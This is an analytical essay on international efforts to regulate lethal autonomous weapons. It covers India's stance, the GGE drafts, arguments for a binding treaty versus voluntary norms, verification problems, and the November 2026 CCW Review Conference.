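The threat from China is a better reason than the one from Pakistan. Pakistan has called for a ban, and would be bound by one if it joined. Sukumar suggested that Pakistan wants a ban because autonomous weapons would give India more options for conventional strikes. If he is right, India's interest is in keeping that advantage. China has also spoken in favour of a ban, but its 2018 description of autonomous weapons is so narrow that it could join one and give up very little. That gives India a reason to insist on a better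 definition, but not to reject a treaty.

In 2016 Sukumar thought the technology gap gave India a reason to want legal limits on LAWS, whereas IDSA treats it as a reason to avoid them. Limits would help India if they held back the countries that are ahead, but hurt it if they let those countries keep their weapons and stopped others from catching up.

IDSA also points to India's dislike of discriminatory treaties. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five recognised nuclear powers to keep their weapons but bars other members from having them. It did join the bans on chemical and biological weapons, perhaps because they apply to everyone equally. A ban on LAWS could do the same, in which case this objection would not rule it out.

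The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a closer comparison. It treats all its members alike, yet India has stayed out. In its 2024 and 2025 explanations of vote, India cited the "legitimate defensive role" of mines and the needs of states with long borders. Military usefulness probably matters more to India than whether a treaty discriminates between states, for LAWS as well as for landmines.

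India's preference for the CCW is the best documented of these reasons, because its diplomats have stated it for years and it fits the change in India's votes. They say the convention balances military necessity with humanitarian concerns. The convention also gives India a veto, which the General Assembly does not.

### The dispute among analysts

Many Indian analysts want India to develop autonomous weapons and help write the rules for them. In *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons*, Reddy (2016) described India as "uniquely placed" to lead the debate. Mohanty suggested that governments start with what they find unacceptable about LAWS and decide how much of warfare they are willing to hand to machines. Gill's order of work put definitions first, and Mohanty's approach might have avoided some of the argument over them.

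Writing for Carnegie in 2024, Bhatt and Bharadwaj defended India's preference for a political instrument as a first step, partly because states still disagree about definitions. They also argued that autonomous weapons are a "crucial military priority" for India on its remote borders and at sea. They cited an uncrewed aircraft that India sent to assess a hijacked ship and a system that dispenses countermeasures. These examples do not support the claim very well, because neither shows that India needs a weapon that selects people as targets.

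Critics see India's position as a delaying tactic. Human Rights Watch lists India among the states investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons, which suggests a motive. However, the United States was also developing such weapons and voted for the 2023 resolution, so investment alone does not explain India's vote. Teicher reported that some governments regarded the insistence on a definition as "a sort of filibuster". India is open to this charge because it advised against defining the key terms in 2016 and wanted more work on definitions in 2024. But in 2025 it proposed a definition and a partial ban, which a government interested only in stalling had little need to do. Rajagopalan does not address this dispute in the texts discussed above.

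The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 gave India much of what it had asked for. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument after some objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president said the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. India proposed roughly the same division in 2025. The work stays in the CCW and needs consensus.

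But that may not prevent the fragmentation India fears. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who says the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere if the CCW remains blocked. If India or another member uses its veto again, those states may write the parallel rules that India has tried for years to avoid.

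## A binding treaty or softer norms

Most governments say they want a treaty on LAWS. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But those against include the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the states best able to build the weapons.

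### The case for a treaty

The best-known supporters of a treaty, including Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, propose to prohibit some LAWS and regulate the rest. In 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning LAWS that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

The ICRC (2026) makes a more specific proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and let the rest target only objects that are military "by nature". A tank or an air-defence radar is military by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes a military objective only because of how soldiers are using it. Software may recognise a tank from its shape or heat, but someone has to know how the farmhouse is being used. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would also ban weapons that people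 cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the GGE, Bonnie Docherty also asked for a ban on systems that target people. For weapons that stayed legal, she wanted limits on targets, time and area, and an assurance that only a human could change the mission. Under these proposals, the officer in the valley could not send her munition to look for men with rifles, but she could probably still send it after radar vehicles if the limits were tight enough for her to foresee the effects.

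Supporters of a binding treaty worry that each government would interpret voluntary rules in its own way. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

A government can also rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Tan (2026) describes a recent American case in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency that relays the Washington Post. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 version relies on human judgement in checking such weapons. By late September the government had not published a replacement, so outsiders could not tell whether that safeguard would survive. States can leave treaties too, but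 usually with more delay and embarrassment. The landmine treaty, for example, requires six months' notice and a full explanation.

Russia replies that no new rules are needed. It told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia is right that the law applies, but a treaty could specify how much an officer must know when she launches a weapon that will choose its target ninety minutes later, which existing law does not.

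### Human control as a legal test

To do that, a treaty would need wording that a military lawyer could apply. The standard of human control in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS is not enough by itself for the officer to judge whether two hours is too long. The draft's practical limits, such as those on duration and area, were only measures that states "should" take.

One of the draft's prohibitions was easier to apply. It barred armed forces from using LAWS if they could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. To comply, the officer would have to explain what her munition might hit and who might be nearby.

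The report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 is weaker, judging by what delegates said about it the following week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | A ban on their use | No such ban, according to Brazil |
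| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No mention, according to Cuba |
| Systems that change their own mission parameters | No significant changes without human intervention | No agreed limit, according to France |

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays the Washington Post's reporting, says that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan adds that this happened on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. Austria's public statement supports part of this account. In it, Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

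The new word order also caused concern, because "control and human judgment" could suggest that something other than a human exercises the control. Docherty had urged states to attach "human" to both words. According to a UN transcript, Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. If other governments read it that way, the phrase adds nothing to the law they already accept.

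The group made more progress on the definition. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that officers have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The officer in the valley gave her munition a class of targets, so his reading settles the doubt left by the Pentagon's wording, although other governments may dispute it.

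Lawyers can apply a legal test even if its wording is vague. They already apply the rule against "excessive" civilian harm by comparing cases. But governments have discussed human control in Geneva for more than a decade and still disagree about fairly simple cases. The ICRC's proposals avoid much of this difficulty because a lawyer can ask whether a weapon targets people, or whether a radar is military by nature, without first defining human control. Even so, a treaty would have to make clear that attacking a tank does not count as targeting the crew inside it.

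### A treaty without the main military powers

Singapore made the best argument against rushing a treaty. It told the September meeting that many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use LAWS stayed out.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In both cases, governments that wanted a ban negotiated it outside the CCW after talks there failed to produce one. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty.

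The landmine treaty seems to have influenced some countries that did not join. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, though it may also have had other military and political reasons. But Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Members have also begun to leave. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in 2025, and that year Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of cluster-munition procurement and proliferation. A treaty on LAWS would face the same pressure if its members thought Russia was gaining an advantage from weapons they had given up.

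The comparison with mines is too optimistic in some ways. A government can count and destroy its mines, but it may be able to make a drone autonomous with a software update. Campaigners against mines could also show decades of civilian injuries, while the public record on LAWS is short and disputed. The military value of autonomy is also growing, because a drone that selects its own target can keep working when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. But most armies do not yet depend on these weapons, so they would give up less now than in ten years.

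Stigma also works better in some countries than in others. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, was behind the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a British government would probably find such public opinion harder to ignore than a Russian one would.

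The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is more encouraging at first sight, because it shows that the consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists it among the convention's five protocols. Governments agreed on it before these lasers were widely used, and the United States, Russia, China and India all joined.

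However, the major powers gave up very little. The protocol forbids only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. LAWS, by contrast, could be useful in almost every part of a war. The design test would also work badly for them, because a manufacturer could say a drone was designed to hunt tanks even if its software could find people just as easily. In den Bosch's focus on capability avoids that loophole but covers far more weapons, which makes agreement harder.

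A treaty without the major powers could therefore stop its members from building or using the worst weapons, and perhaps from selling them. But it would do little to protect civilians from the army of a country that had refused to join.

### Checking compliance

Governments would be unlikely to hand over a weapon's code even if its owner could not change the software after an inspection. Turkey stated that nothing in the GGE's report should require it to share source code or training data. The December draft relied on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and did not provide for international inspectors.

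Supporters can reply that the laser ban has no inspection system either, and that many rules of humanitarian law depend on investigations after an attack. Governments that accept those rules would be inconsistent if they rejected a treaty on LAWS only because inspections would be imperfect. But many armies would have a strong incentive to cheat on a LAWS treaty, which few had with the laser ban.

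Good records would make a treaty easier to verify. A munition could store what its sensors detected, what the operator saw and whether she approved the strike. A government could still falsify or withhold these records, but investigators could compare any they received with witness accounts and damage on the ground. Brazil complained that the GGE's final report had dropped its references to traceability. Those references might have encouraged states to keep such records, so governments that opposed them have weak grounds to object that nobody could verify a treaty.

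Accounts from 2026 of a Russian drone choosing its own target in Ukraine are also hard to check. Some drones carry software that follows a target after a pilot has chosen it, so they can finish the attack if they lose their radio link. To a witness, this may look the same as a drone choosing the target itself. Wreckage can show that a drone had the cameras and processors to select a target, but rarely that it did so in a particular strike. The "autonomous" label for the V2U came from Ukrainian intelligence.

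ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances in conflict zones, but not widely. The accounts from Ukraine are plausible, but confirming them would require flight records or testimony from the drone operators.

### Whether voluntary norms hold

An advantage of softer norms is that governments can adopt them quickly. The clearest test of such norms is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that produce voluntary declarations. In 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's document. At the next summit, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the document, and the United States, China and India were not among them.

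The refusals to sign at REAIM weaken the main argument for softer norms, which is that the major powers will accept them when they would reject a treaty. Rajagopalan and her co-authors recommend political measures as a first step for that reason, but major powers may reject these too. The refusals do not show that governments break voluntary promises, since a country that declines to sign has made none. The two summits also produced different documents, which limits the comparison between them.

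India's refusal is particularly important because India says it prefers a political instrument on LAWS for now. If it will not endorse a voluntary declaration, critics may doubt that it wants any effective norms. India could reply that it objects to the forum, since REAIM is outside the CCW and India has long opposed parallel sets of rules. That reply would be consistent with its other statements, but it would oblige India to support strong voluntary rules inside the CCW.

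India made one useful suggestion in September 2026, when it proposed that the GGE become a place where states discuss how they are carrying out its guiding principles and the newly agreed elements, and exchange good practice. The United States also favoured voluntary exchanges, as a way to build confidence. These exchanges could show which governments have turned the principles into orders and training. They would be less useful for finding abuses, because each government would decide what to disclose.

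### The November 2026 conference

By the autumn, governments had two proposals for treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. An "instrument" could be a non-binding text, so not all 163 countries had endorsed a treaty.

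The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without launching treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that wants new law, but ABC News reports the same outcome.

According to Løvold, early in the week a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. He describes the United States and Russia as chipping away at the text. Supporters then offered several concessions, including an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

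At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and its head of delegation was said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

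The members agreed to develop an instrument by consensus by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian, notes that the instrument may carry no legal obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description is more accurate because, although the members kept the talks going, Russia, the United States or any other member can still stop the instrument from becoming a treaty.

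Neither Løvold nor ABC News describes what India or China did at the conference. Both countries must have let the final text pass, because a single objection would have blocked it. In September, China had asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, without saying whether it should lead to a treaty. India had asked for enough time to continue "deliberations" and for a decision by consensus, and the talks will now continue by consensus for two more years.
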